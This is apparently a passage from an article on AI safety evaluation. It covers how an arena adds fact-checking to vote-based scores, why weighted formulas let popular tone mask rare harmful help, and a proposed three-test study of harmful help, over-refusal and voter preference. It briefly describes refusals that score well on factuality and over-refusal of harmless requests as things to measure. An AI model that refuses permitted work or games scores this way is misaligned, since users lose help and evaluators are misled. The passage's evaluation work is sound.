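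**The factuality adjustment**, from July 2026, combines direct checks with votes. Arena samples battles at random, extracts the claims that someone could verify online, and has search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average wins the factuality comparison, and a larger margin counts as a stronger win. The Bradley-Terry fit then minimizes, in outline,

(1 − w) × (loss on votes) + w × (loss on factuality),

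plus a small penalty on large scores. The default weight w is 25%, and readers have to switch the adjustment on.

Refusals could be graded the way Arena grades answers that make no checkable claims. Such an answer ties with one whose claims are true overall and beats one whose claims are false. A model whose answers contain no checkable claims can therefore do well on factuality, and the votes are meant to penalize it for being unhelpful.

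The checks cover over two million claims, and 87% of those in text battles were true. Factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation with voters' preferences. As the weight on factuality rose, OpenAI's and Grok's scores generally rose or stayed flat, while Claude's and Gemini's fell or stayed flat. Voters evidently miss much of what a fact-checker catches, and they may also miss harms that take expertise to spot.

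The same formula would work badly for rare harms. Suppose B leads A by 20 points in votes because people like its tone, while A leads B by 3 points in graded comparisons because it gives harmful help a tenth as often as B. With a 25% weight on harm, B would still lead by about 14 points. Even with all the weight on harm, A would lead by only 3 points. A safety study should therefore keep the failure rate as a separate requirement that votes cannot offset.

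### A study that uses both

Votes remain useful for problems that a grader can't easily define. A grader can count refusals of harmless requests, but people can judge whether a warning was patronizing or whether a careful answer still helped. Voters also try prompts that no test author thought of.

To start the study, the developer could draw 3,000 dangerous prompts and 1,000 harmless ones at random from recent arena traffic, give all of them to A and B, and fix three conditions in advance.

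| Question | Evidence | A passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Does A rarely give harmful help? | Grades on 3,000 dangerous prompts | It fails on at most eight |
| Does A refuse too much? | Grades on 1,000 harmless prompts | The upper limit on its extra refusals over B is below 3 percentage points |
| Do people like A's answers about as well? | 1,000 votes on the harmless prompts | The lower limit on its gap over B is above −30 points |

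A must pass all three tests, so each can keep its own 5% error rate without a correction for multiple claims. The study could certify A wrongly only by passing it on a condition that is false, and each test allows that at most 5% of the time. If A fails on 0.1% of dangerous prompts, both models refuse 5% of harmless ones, and voters like them equally, A would pass all three tests about two thirds of the time. Most of the risk that A misses certification comes from the votes, so extra money should go first to collecting more of them.

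The developer can also use votes to choose which answers to inspect next. When a weak model unexpectedly beats a strong one on a dangerous prompt, someone should read both answers. If the winner gave harmful help, the prompt belongs in the next private test set. The developer can't count it towards the current failure rate, because they picked it after seeing a model fail.
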